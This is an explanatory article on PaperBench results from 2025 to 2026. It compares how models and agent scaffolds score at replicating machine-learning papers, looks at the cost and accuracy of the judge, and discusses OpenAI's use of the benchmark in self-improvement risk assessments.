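Later work on other benchmarks found similar effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's success rate on customer-service tasks ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the scaffold, though with only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, about half of that range could be noise. On the corrected version of CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task with at least one scaffold, but neither solved them all with the same scaffold. A scaffold can thus change which tasks a model solves as well as how many. Likewise, on PaperBench, Claude did better with IterativeAgent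 on six papers even though its average fell.

IterativeAgent had little or no advantage over BasicAgent in the 2026 runs by Chen and colleagues. Gemini-3-Flash scored only 1.3 points more with IterativeAgent, and GLM-5 scored 0.2 points less. IterativeAgent cost over four times as much per paper with Gemini-3-Flash ($27 against $6) and eleven times as much with GLM-5 ($55 against $5). The large gains of 2025 were probably specific to models that ended their runs too early.

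### Why the reasoning models did not lead

With BasicAgent, a model without reasoning training came first, and the three reasoning models came second, third and last. The Decoder concluded that basic reasoning abilities do not improve replication. The results for o1 are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It had the highest score of all with IterativeAgent, which did not let it stop early, and even with BasicAgent it scored three times as high as GPT-4o, a model from the same company.

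A better explanation is that the reasoning models of early 2025 were good at working through a problem before answering, while PaperBench requires a separate skill, taking hundreds of small actions that each depend on the result of the last. This would explain why the models tried to complete the whole task in one message.

DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), supports this, listing R1's inability to use tools such as search engines and calculators as a limitation. DeepSeek had also done little reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on software engineering, because testing each attempt took too long. As a result, R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek-V3, the lab's earlier model without reasoning training.

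OpenAI's tests of o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs from GitHub, suggest that the model could write code but needed a suitable scaffold. It fixed 39% of the bugs with a public scaffold called Agentless and 61% with an internal one made for editing and debugging files step by step, though the two tests used slightly different versions of the model. o3-mini therefore knows far more about programming than its 2.6% replication score implies. It is also a small model, and size may matter more in a 12-hour task than in a short one.

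METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, found similar results in an earlier evaluation of o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks in autonomy and AI research. The two models did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, although METR could not rule out that they were capable of more.

These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the six models also differ in size, training data and developer. Isolating it would require running the same model with and without reasoning. The reasoning models tested were also an early generation. On April 16, two weeks after PaperBench launched, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini, which can search the web and run Python while reasoning.

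### Differences between papers and between runs

The results behind the 21% average vary widely between papers. For seven of the 20 papers, the table shows the average score over three runs for the two leading models, each in its best combination.

| Subject of the paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | o1, IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical inference with diffusion models | 41.4% | 46.6% |
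| Adapting image classifiers with learned masks | 30.9% | 45.2% |
| Predicting which examples a language model will forget | 29.7% | 21.2% |
| Making an image-and-text model robust to attacks | 29.6% | 18.2% |
| Keeping generated text on topic | 10.8% | 13.9% |
| Forgetting when fine-tuning reinforcement learning models | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with split and combined policies | 5.4% | 17.7% |

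Scores seem to depend on the paper's field. Claude averaged 30% on the three papers about probabilistic methods and 14% on the four about reinforcement learning, while o1 averaged 33% and 18%. One likely reason is that experiments in statistical inference often use small artificial datasets, while reinforcement learning requires a working simulator and long training. But seven papers are too few to be sure, and the rubrics differ in how they divide the credit.

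The paper on inference with diffusion models was unusually easy for almost every model. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 36% on it, ahead of o1's 23% with the same scaffold, and the paper accounted for 30% of R1's total score. One of the weakest models tested, o3-mini, scored 68% on it, the highest score of any 12-hour run.

Repeated runs by the same agent on the same paper could differ just as much. Claude with BasicAgent scored 13%, 10% and 36% on a paper about choosing small training sets. o1 with IterativeAgent scored 21%, 0% and 29% on the paper about neural networks that solve differential equations. Starace and colleagues therefore recommend several runs per paper.

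### What the experiment cost

The estimate of about $400 for one attempt by o1 is for IterativeAgent, which keeps calling the model for the full 12 hours. A BasicAgent run that ends early should cost less. Since o1 made little progress after the first hour, Starace and colleagues suggest that shorter runs could save money without losing much progress.

Grading added $66 per attempt. This is a lot for a small model like o3-mini, and it is because the judge marks each requirement separately and receives the paper and the relevant files again every time. Papers have 416 requirements on average, so the judge processes about 50 million tokens (word fragments) to grade one submission. At $66 each, grading the study's 646 runs would cost about $43,000.

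Using o1 as the judge raised the cost to $830 per submission and the F1 from 0.83 to 0.84. Starace and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour. They also tried merging detailed requirements into broader ones that the judge could grade together. This cut the cost of grading one test submission by a factor of ten with a slight loss of accuracy, but it worked poorly in some other cases, and they kept the full rubrics for their results.

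## 2025 to 2026: full PaperBench runs with newer models

Scores on full PaperBench runs, in which the evaluators execute the submitted code, rose slowly after the first round. In April 2025, the better of OpenAI's two new models scored 24%, about the same as o1. The highest score Chen and colleagues measured in 2026 was 33.7%, which required a purpose-built scaffold. Scores near 90% from the same period are for the easier code-only task.

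Few scores are available for the months in between. OpenAI tested several more systems in 2025, but on only half of PaperBench's papers. It published the scores in charts and reported little more than the systems' ranking in the text. In 2026 it replaced PaperBench with other tests.

### o3 and o4-mini in April 2025

OpenAI included PaperBench in its system card, or safety report, for o3 and o4-mini. It was one of the tests for "AI self-improvement", the possibility that a model could do AI research itself or greatly speed it up. OpenAI ran the models on all 20 papers at high reasoning effort and disabled web browsing because information about the papers is available online. o4-mini scored 24%, o1 scored 23% and o3 scored 18%. These scores are for a single attempt, not the best of several.

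OpenAI does not name the scaffold, the time limit or the hardware. It probably used IterativeAgent or something like it, because its result for o1 is close to the 24.4% that Starace and colleagues measured with IterativeAgent and far from the 13.2% they measured with BasicAgent. If so, losing web access lowered o1's score very little, and o4-mini was not meaningfully better than o1 at this task.

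The low score for o3 is odd because o3 was the larger and generally stronger of the two new models. In the same card, it beat o4-mini by 44% to 39% at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI does not explain the low score. o3 also trailed o4-mini on CORE-Bench Hard with the Princeton team's scaffolds, but did far better with a plain ReAct loop. A poor match between o3 and the scaffold could also explain its PaperBench score, but nobody appears to have tested this.

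### From 20 papers to ten

The next PaperBench result came in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI cut the test to ten papers, each needing less than 10 GB of outside data, and used the same limit for its other PaperBench results that year. It does not explain the choice or list the ten papers, though an evaluation is easier to run without large downloads.

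Scores on the ten papers can't be compared with the 24% from April or the 21.0% from the original study, because papers differ so much in difficulty that the average depends heavily on which ones are chosen. In the 2026 results from Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 29.5% over all 20 papers, but its scores on individual papers ranged from 1.5% to 57.1%. With that spread, the average over ten papers picked at random would typically be about 4 points above or below the average over all 20.

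OpenAI's ten papers are not a random sample either, because OpenAI limited how much outside data they could require. That limit favors papers whose experiments use small or artificial datasets, such as those on statistical inference, and agents score well on these. It also favors reinforcement learning papers, which generate their data in a simulator, and agents score badly on those. So it's hard to tell whether the subset is easier or harder than the full set.

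Small differences in average score are also less meaningful on the subset. Because it has ten papers, scoring ten points higher on one paper raises a model's average by one point. Repeated attempts by the same agent at one paper can easily differ by more than ten points.

### July to December 2025

The table shows what OpenAI wrote about each model's result. "Highest so far" means the highest of OpenAI's own models.

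| Model | Date of card | Papers | Reasoning effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 | high | 24% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20 | high | 18% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 10 | high | similar to o3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 10 | high | highest so far |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 10 | extra high | above GPT-5.1, highest so far |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 10 | high | one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
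| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 18, 2025 | 10 | extra high | above both, highest so far |

These appear to be full runs rather than code-only scores, because OpenAI's description of the test includes running the experiments and cites PaperBench's full count of 8,316 requirements, even for the ten-paper version.

ChatGPT agent did no better than o3, with or without browsing. OpenAI notes that browsing did not help even though the published papers' code is online. The ban on browsing therefore probably made little difference to OpenAI's scores at the time. A stronger agent might use the web better, either to look up missing details or to find code it is not supposed to use.

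OpenAI reports that GPT-5 then took first place, and describes its gains across all the self-improvement tests as modest. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI built for long coding tasks, set the next record, and OpenAI also called its gains modest. When its context window (the text a model can take in at once) fills up, the model can compress its history and continue in a new one.

The PaperBench results give little sign of a large benefit from using several context windows, though this ought to help an agent that works for many hours. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 came within one point of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on PaperBench, with a lower effort setting. GPT-5.2 was 11 points behind on a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and OpenAI pointed to the older model's use of several context windows. GPT-5.2 may have been better at other parts of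 replication, which would hide the effect on PaperBench.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published a week later, reports that GPT-5.2-Codex beat both models. Part of its lead over GPT-5.2 could come from the higher effort setting. OpenAI does not state the size of the lead in the text.

The one-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is too small to rank them. OpenAI also warns in its card that its error bars can be too narrow for very small problem sets, and this one has only ten papers. OpenAI calculates the error bars by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, so they capture how much the model varies on the same problems but not how much the problems vary in difficulty.

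METR tested the same models on different tasks, which gives a rough measure of the pace of progress. It estimates the length of task, in the time a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimates in OpenAI's cards are about 1.5 hours for o3, 2.25 hours for GPT-5 and 2.7 hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last two have wide margins of error, with lower bounds of a little over an hour and upper bounds between four and six hours. These results are consistent with steady but modest gains through 2025.

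### The "High" threshold

OpenAI used PaperBench to help decide whether its models had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines this threshold as "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer".

OpenAI concluded that none of these models reached High. It reasoned that o3 and o4-mini could handle well-specified coding tasks but did poorly on more realistic or open-ended ones. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, it said the test results were enough to rule out High.

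PaperBench was only one piece of evidence for this, and OpenAI does not state what PaperBench score would count as High. Models have more obvious room to improve on another test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model has to find the cause of each problem from the code, logs and experiment data. GPT-5 solved 2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 8%.

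OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. A low score can therefore rule out High only if the remaining gap is too wide for such improvements to close. The 2026 results show that a better scaffold can add ten points or more on PaperBench, so a replication score on its own is fairly weak evidence that a model is below High, although OpenAI's conclusion may still be right.

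### System cards without PaperBench

By February 2026, OpenAI no longer included PaperBench in its self-improvement tests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it reported results only on OpenAI-Proof Q&A and Monorepo-Bench, in which a model must reproduce changes to a large internal codebase and pass hidden tests. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI added back MLE-Bench, a set of data science competitions. For GPT-5.5, it also used 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% on these bugs, not significantly better than GPT-5.4. OpenAI again concluded that none of the three models reached its High capability level for self-improvement.

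OpenAI gives no reason for dropping PaperBench in these assessments. A lack of room for improvement is unlikely to be the reason, since GPT-5.5 scored only 29.5% in the test by Chen and colleagues. Cost and the age of the papers may have been factors. By 2026, the papers' code had been public long enough to end up in a new model's training data, whereas Monorepo-Bench and the debugging test use OpenAI's private code and experiments. The change ended a series of results that at least compared successive models on the same papers.

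### Three models on all 20 papers

Chen and colleagues provide the numbers that OpenAI's later cards lack. They ran full evaluations on all 20 papers, with 24 hours and one H20 GPU per paper and GPT-5.4 as the judge. They mainly wanted to test AiScientist, their own scaffold, in which several specialized agents work together. They compared it with PaperBench's two standard scaffolds, using Google's Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex at extra high effort.

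| Model | Scaffold | Replication score | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 29.45% | $33.05 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | BasicAgent | 19.26% | $6.25 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | IterativeAgent | 20.60% | $27.44 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | AiScientist | 30.52% | $15.67 |
| GLM-5 | BasicAgent | 22.58% | $4.90 |
| GLM-5 | IterativeAgent | 22.37% | $54.90 |
| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 33.73% | $12.20 |

AiScientist scored 9.9 points higher than the better standard scaffold with Gemini-3-Flash and 11.2 points higher with GLM-5. With both models, it beat both standard scaffolds on all 20 papers, a result too consistent to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues give no standard errors for PaperBench and say the cost of grading limited how often they could repeat it.

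AiScientist's lead over Codex is less certain. With GLM-5, AiScientist scored 4.3 points more than Codex with GPT-5.5 and did better on 14 of the 20 papers. That lead is only about twice its standard error, estimated from how much the difference varies between papers. With Gemini-3-Flash, the lead is one point, too small to be meaningful. Chen and colleagues treat Codex as a reference point, not a controlled comparison, because both the model and the scaffold differ.

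Even so, a cheap model with a good scaffold could match GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent. The study does not report results for GPT-5.5 with AiScientist, so it is unclear whether the scaffold would help a stronger model as much.

### Comparison with the scores of 2025

The newer models' scores seem to show little progress in a year. With BasicAgent, GLM-5 scored 22.6% and Gemini-3-Flash 19.3%, compared with 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original study. GPT-5.5 scored 5 points more than o1 did with IterativeAgent. All these scores are below the 41% that Chen and colleagues cite for machine learning PhDs, who attempted only a few of the papers.

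The rate of progress is hard to measure because the test changed. The 2026 agents had twice as much time and a larger GPU, which could have raised their scores, but GPT-5.4 may be a stricter judge than o3-mini was, and that would have lowered them. Chen and colleagues report no check of GPT-5.4 against human graders. They also did not regrade any of the 2025 submissions, which would have shown whether GPT-5.4 is stricter.

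Gemini-3-Flash is one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, so its score is weak evidence of how well the best models available at the time could do. GPT-5.5 was a leading model, but Codex took far fewer steps than the other agents and may have stopped well before the 24-hour limit, as o1 did with BasicAgent in 2025. If so, 29.5% underestimates what GPT-5.5 can do. Developers have since released stronger models.

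The fall in cost is much clearer than the rise in scores. GLM-5 with BasicAgent came within two points of o1's 24.4% for $4.90 per paper, compared with an estimated $400 per attempt for o1. This comparison has the same problems with judges and hardware, but they could hardly explain an 80-fold difference in cost.

Grading has not become cheaper at the same rate. Grading 20 submissions with GPT-5.4 as the judge costs about $832, or $42 each. Running AiScientist with GLM-5 on all 20 papers costs $244, so grading the work costs more than three times as much as producing it. This helps explain why researchers rarely do full runs and seldom repeat them.

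### Differences between papers

The averages again cover papers with very different scores. The table shows ten of the 20 papers. The column for GLM-5 with a standard scaffold gives the higher of its scores with BasicAgent and IterativeAgent.

| Subject of the paper | GPT-5.5, Codex | GLM-5, standard scaffold | GLM-5, AiScientist | Gemini-3-Flash, AiScientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximating probability distributions | 56.7% | 51.5% | 61.1% | 56.6% |
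| Neural networks that solve differential equations | 40.6% | 25.8% | 58.8% | 49.9% |
| Adapting image classifiers with learned masks | 57.1% | 41.3% | 44.1% | 36.8% |
| How training makes a language model less toxic | 45.7% | 35.0% | 40.6% | 30.0% |
| Making an image-and-text model robust to attacks | 30.1% | 27.6% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Predicting which examples a language model will forget | 9.4% | 25.1% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
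| Keeping generated text on topic | 32.3% | 8.8% | 14.8% | 20.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with split and combined policies | 18.2% | 7.0% | 31.7% | 19.9% |
| Using explanations to improve reinforcement learning | 7.9% | 6.6% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Forgetting when fine-tuning reinforcement learning models | 1.5% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 10.1% |

The gap between fields was wider than in 2025. On the three papers about statistical inference, GPT-5.5 averaged 50%, and AiScientist averaged 53% with GLM-5 and 56% with Gemini-3-Flash. In 2025, o1 averaged 33% on papers of this kind. On the four reinforcement learning papers, GPT-5.5 averaged 10% and AiScientist 19% to 20%, compared with o1's 18%. If the judges are even roughly comparable, most of the progress was in fields where experiments are small and quick to run, and there was almost none in reinforcement learning. Seven papers are too few to establish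 this firmly, but the pattern is the same for all three agents.

AiScientist's benefit also varied between papers. It raised GLM-5's score by an average of 8.4 points over the better standard scaffold on each paper. A third of the total gain came from two papers, the one on differential equations (33 points) and the one on split and combined policies (25 points). On six papers, the gain was less than 5 points.

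Scaffolds with nearly equal average scores can also differ widely on individual papers. With Gemini-3-Flash, the two standard scaffolds were only 1.3 points apart overall, but BasicAgent scored 25% and IterativeAgent 3% on a paper about shrinking language models. On one of the statistical inference papers, BasicAgent scored 21% and IterativeAgent 45%. Some of these differences must be due to luck.

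Chen and colleagues report only total scores, not separate scores for code, execution and results. An agent that scored 33.7% may therefore have matched many of the published results or hardly any.

### How AiScientist keeps track of its work

Over 24 hours, an agent produces far more notes on the paper, code, error messages, logs and results than fit in a model's context window. A single agent has to trim this history and may lose something it needs later. A team of agents can divide the work, but if they pass each other only short summaries, details get lost. An agent might then spend an hour on a fix that another has already tried.

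AiScientist's answer is to keep the details in files that all the agents share. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, decides what should happen next but does not hold the full history. It calls on specialist agents in the same way that it would use a tool:

- One reads the paper and extracts the methods, datasets, target results and anything left unclear.
- One turns this into an ordered list of tasks, based on importance, feasibility and which tasks depend on others.
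- One writes the code and the setup scripts.
- One runs the experiments, compares the results with the paper's and diagnoses failures.

A general helper also handles jobs such as finding a dataset. Specialists can hand small tasks to subagents, which have read-only access to the shared files by default.

Chen and colleagues call the file system File-as-Bus. Each file has a stated purpose and rules about who may write to it, who should read it, and how it can change. Agents can only add to the logs of coding decisions and experiments, so they can't erase the record of a failure. Analyses and plans have a current version, but earlier versions remain available. Agents edit the code directly, and the logs record the reasons for the edits.

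At each step $t$, a specialist $\pi_j$ receives a short instruction $d_t$ and an index of the available files, $m_t$. It opens the files it needs from the workspace $W_t$, does its work, and returns a summary $s_t$ together with a set of changes to the files, $\Delta W_t$:

$$(s_t, \Delta W_t) = \pi_j(d_t, m_t; W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = U(W_t, \Delta W_t)$$

The function $U$ applies the changes. Only the summary goes to the Orchestrator, while the details stay in the workspace.

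Suppose a trained classifier is ten points less accurate than the one in the paper. The experiment specialist records the run in a log and notes that the images may be the wrong size. The Orchestrator reads a short summary and assigns the fix to the coding specialist, which reads the results of earlier runs in the log and changes the image processing. If the accuracy is still too low six hours later, a newly called specialist can read in the log that image size has already been ruled out.

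### What the shared files contribute

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the shared files by running AiScientist with GLM-5 but without File-as-Bus. The PaperBench average fell by 6.41 points, from 33.7% to 27.3%, which was still 4.7 points above BasicAgent. The shared files therefore account for somewhat more than half of AiScientist's advantage with this model. The rest comes from the division into specialists and any other differences between the two scaffolds, such as the prompts. They did not test a single agent with the same filing system, which would have shown whether the specialists are necessary.

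A second benchmark, MLE-Bench Lite, supports the result. It has 22 machine learning competitions, and its main score is the share in which an agent does well enough to win a medal. Chen and colleagues ran each agent three times. AiScientist won medals in 82% of cases with either model, compared with 68% for Codex with GPT-5.5. Without the shared files, AiScientist's rate with GLM-5 fell to 50%. It still produced valid entries and won about as many bronze medals, but far fewer silver and gold ones. This suggests that the agents could build something that worked without the shared files but needed them to keep improving it.

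On MLE-Bench Lite, Codex improved quickly in the first few hours and then leveled off. AiScientist started more slowly, presumably because it spent time reading and planning, but kept improving after Codex had stopped. On PaperBench in 2025, o1 had also leveled off early.

Taking more steps did not by itself lead to better replications. On PaperBench, IterativeAgent also took many steps, but it used fewer of them than AiScientist did to write code, run experiments and check the results. AiScientist's higher-scoring attempts used fewer steps for experiments and more for checking than its lower-scoring ones. When AiScientist ran without the shared files, the higher-scoring attempts needed many more coding and experiment steps than the lower-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues think this is because agents without a record have to repeat work. That is plausible, but the higher- and lower-scoring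 attempts were on different papers, which could explain some of the difference.

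## 2025 to 2026: scores for code that is graded but not run

Scores on PaperBench Code-Dev rose from 43.4% for o1 in April 2025 to 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, while full-run averages were still about 30%. Better models probably account for most of the rise in Code-Dev scores, but the judge also changed, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown. In 2025, the highest scores came from scaffolds built for the task. By August 2026, four models using only BasicAgent had outscored the best 2025 system.

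### o1 in April 2025

Starace and colleagues tested only one agent, o1 with IterativeAgent, on Code-Dev itself, and used o3-mini as the judge. They don't list separate settings for this test, but their main runs used three attempts of up to 12 hours per paper.

Later papers mostly compare their results with a different set of scores, which count only the code requirements in the original full runs. On this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% with BasicAgent and 27.5% with IterativeAgent, while o1 scored 19.5% with BasicAgent and 43.3% with IterativeAgent. o1's 43.3% is almost identical to its Code-Dev score, so using these scores in place of Code-Dev scores seems fair for the models of the time. It could be unfair to a newer agent that spends hours of a full run on experiments, since in Code-Dev it could spend those hours on code.

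Code-only scores are weak predictors of full-run scores. For o1, Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between the two, where 1 would be perfect.

### PaperCoder

Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, introduced PaperCoder. With BasicAgent, the model decides for itself what to do at each step. PaperCoder instead takes the model through a fixed series of prompts in three stages:

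1. In planning, the model writes an overall plan, a list of files with diagrams of how they fit together, the order in which to write them, and a configuration file for settings such as the learning rate.
2. In analysis, it goes through the files one by one and works out what each must take in, produce and compute according to the paper.
3. In coding, it writes the files in the planned order, and sees the paper, the plans and all the earlier files each time.

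The order matters because files depend on each other. For example, a training script has to import the network from the file that defines it. Seo and colleagues added the planning steps one at a time on a separate set of papers. Adding the list of files and diagrams lowered the code's score from 3.40 to 3.13 on a five-point scale, and then adding the order raised it to 3.60.

On Code-Dev, PaperCoder scored 45.1% with o3-mini and 51.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over three runs. The best standard scaffold scored 16.4% with o3-mini and 35.4% with Claude. The gain was almost twice as large for o3-mini, probably because that model had trouble using tools, which PaperCoder doesn't require.

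PaperCoder writes code without running it. To test it, Seo and colleagues ran the code for five papers and fixed the errors by hand, changing 0.81% of the lines on average. They also graded replications of ten PaperBench papers on the full rubric, with a language model repairing any code that crashed. PaperCoder scored 28.5% and IterativeAgent 11.2%.

### DeepCode

The next large increase came in December 2025, when *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 73.5% for a system developed at the University of Hong Kong. The system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with o3-mini as the judge, and the score was averaged over three runs per paper. *DeepCode* states no time limit. The cost was about $9 per paper.

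DeepCode splits a paper at its headings so that agents can look up only the parts they need. One agent maps out the methods and experiments, and another collects the equations, pseudocode and settings. A third merges their work into a blueprint that specifies every file, class and function.

DeepCode then writes one file at a time. After each file, it clears the conversation and keeps a short summary of what the file is for, which functions other files can call, and what it depends on. When it writes the training script, for example, it works from the blueprint and the summaries of the relevant files instead of all the code so far. It can also look up code from related projects, but not from the authors' repository. At the end, it checks for missing or faulty files, runs the code on test data and repairs what fails.

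Li and colleagues tested these parts separately:

- The summaries made the largest difference. On three papers, DeepCode scored between 33% and 43% when it simply dropped old messages to save space, and between 70% and 92% with the summaries. On two others, the gain was 10 points. The alternative may have been unusually poor, though, because Claude Code scored 63% and 82% on two of the first three papers with the same model.
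- Looking up related code raised scores by up to 70% in relative terms with the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly at all with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- The final checks and repairs raised scores on three papers from 69–81% to 73–84%.

DeepCode's scores also varied much less by field than scores from full runs. It averaged 72% on the four reinforcement learning papers and 79% on the three statistical inference papers. In the 2026 full runs, GPT-5.5 averaged 10% on the first group and 50% on the second.

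### DeepCode against coding agents and PhDs

On five of the papers, Li and colleagues also compared DeepCode with three commercial coding agents, including Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Agent | Model | Average on five papers |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5-Codex | 40.0% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% |
| DeepCode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |

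DeepCode's 85.4% matches its score on the first of three runs on these papers. The average of all three is 82%, which reduces its lead over Claude Code from 27 points to 23. That is still a large difference between scaffolds using the same model. Li and colleagues do not report how long the commercial agents worked, so early stopping could explain some of the difference.

Codex used a different model, but its low score also seems partly due to the scaffold. One paper, on reinforcement learning, appears both in this comparison and in a test of DeepCode with GPT-5. DeepCode scored at least 69% on it and Codex 41%.

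*DeepCode* claims that its system surpassed human experts. On three papers, the system averaged 75.9%, compared with 72.4% for the machine learning PhDs whom Starace and colleagues had recruited. The appendix gives a slightly higher figure for the system, 76.7%. The comparison puts DeepCode at a disadvantage in one respect, because it uses the system's average but the best of three human attempts at each paper.

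However, the PhDs' 72.4% is their score on the code part of a full replication, in which they also had to run the experiments and match the results, while DeepCode only had to write code. The human score is also based on three submissions, graded by a judge that often errs on code, so a lead of about 4 points is too small to show that DeepCode was better. The result does show that DeepCode's code met about as many of the requirements as the best human code on these papers.

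### Other purpose-built systems

ReproAgent, from Hu and colleagues, came out in August 2026 and scored 73.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tie with DeepCode. It turns the paper into a list of requirements, such as a particular loss function, and assigns each one to a file. After writing the code, it checks each requirement against its file and adds whatever is missing. It also collects relevant code from projects the paper cites. With the weaker Gemini-3-Flash, removing the requirements cut the score from 39.7% to 25.6%, and removing the outside code cut it to 21.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also depended heavily on outside code in DeepCode.

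Hu and colleagues list three other systems between PaperCoder and DeepCode: AutoP2C (49.2%), AutoReproduce (49.6%) and Deep-Reproducer (63.2%). The listed scores were obtained with different models. PaperCoder's is the 45.1% it scored with o3-mini, although it scored 51.1% with Claude.

Comparisons between systems that use the same model are more useful. HiRAS, a scaffold from April 2026, outscored PaperCoder by 57.4% to 40.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 45.7% to 36.9% with Qwen3-Coder, according to Wizwand's *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)*, a page that collects published scores. The highest score Wizwand lists for a purpose-built system is 78.2%, for STORM-Combined, on its *software engineering* page.

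### Model makers' scores in 2026

In 2026, model makers began to advertise PaperBench scores far above any full-run score. LLM Stats, another site that collects benchmark results, lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The site marks the score as reported by the company and doesn't give the variant, the scaffold or the judge. The score is almost certainly code-only, since it is about twice the best full-run averages of 2026.

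Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on August 3. The announcement claims that the model reproduced published experiments and devised methods that beat the original papers, but it gives no PaperBench score. The score is in the model's technical description by Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The results table there has a row labeled simply "PaperBench", and a note below explains that the scores are from Code-Dev. Qwen used BasicAgent for the test, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and averaged three runs of up to 12 hours. The table also has scores for four other models:

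| Model | Developer | Code-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 64.8% |

Qwen warns that Fable 5's results may involve "fallbacks", which presumably means that another model answered some of the requests. Qwen gives no margins of error, but DeepCode's variation between runs suggests a standard error of about one point for such an average. Qwen3.8-Max's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be due to luck or a bias of this particular judge, but the 28-point gap between the two Qwen models is too large to be luck.

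The main steps in the series are:

| Date | Model and scaffold | Judge | Runs per paper | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o1, IterativeAgent | o3-mini | probably 3 | probably 12 hours | 43.4% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PaperCoder | o3-mini | 3 | not stated | 51.1% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepCode | o3-mini | 3 | not stated | 73.5% |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.5, scaffold not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | 63.5% |
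| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 12 hours | 80.3% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 12 hours | 93.0% |

### Better models or better scaffolds?

BasicAgent scored 35.4% and PaperCoder 51.1% with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the improvement came from the scaffold. Most of the further gain from PaperCoder to DeepCode probably came from a newer model. Li and colleagues ran DeepCode with several models on three papers. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored between 48% and 57%, about the same as PaperCoder's average over all 20 papers with that model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored between 72% and 82%. The scaffold and the judge stayed the same, so the newer model raised scores by roughly 25 points.

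The model matters just as much for ReproAgent, which scored 34 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Gemini-3-Flash. Purpose-built scaffolds helped the models of 2025 but could not make up for a weak model. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored only about 29% with the DeepCode scaffold.

By August 2026, strong models no longer needed such a scaffold to score high. BasicAgent has no blueprint, file summaries or separate checking stage, yet four of the five models in Qwen's table scored higher with it than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with DeepCode. These four models presumably do much of the planning and checking unprompted. A purpose-built scaffold might still help them, but Qwen3.8-Max can gain at most 7 more points on this benchmark.

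Qwen's tests used the same 12-hour limit and three runs as the original BasicAgent tests, so a longer time limit does not explain the rise in scores. Newer models may use the time better than o1, which made little progress after the first hour.

### The change of judge

The judge was o3-mini for every score in the table up to DeepCode's. Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, and a different judge can change a score even if that judge is no more lenient.

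Suppose a submission truly meets a share $p$ of the requirements. The judge wrongly fails a share $a$ of the correct code and wrongly passes a share $b$ of the faulty code. The reported score is then

$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

A more accurate judge raises the scores of good submissions and lowers those of poor ones. If the judge wrongly fails 20% of the requirements a submission meets and wrongly passes 20% of those it doesn't, a submission that meets 90% of the requirements scores 74%, and one that meets 30% scores 38%. If both error rates are 5%, the scores are 86% and 32%.

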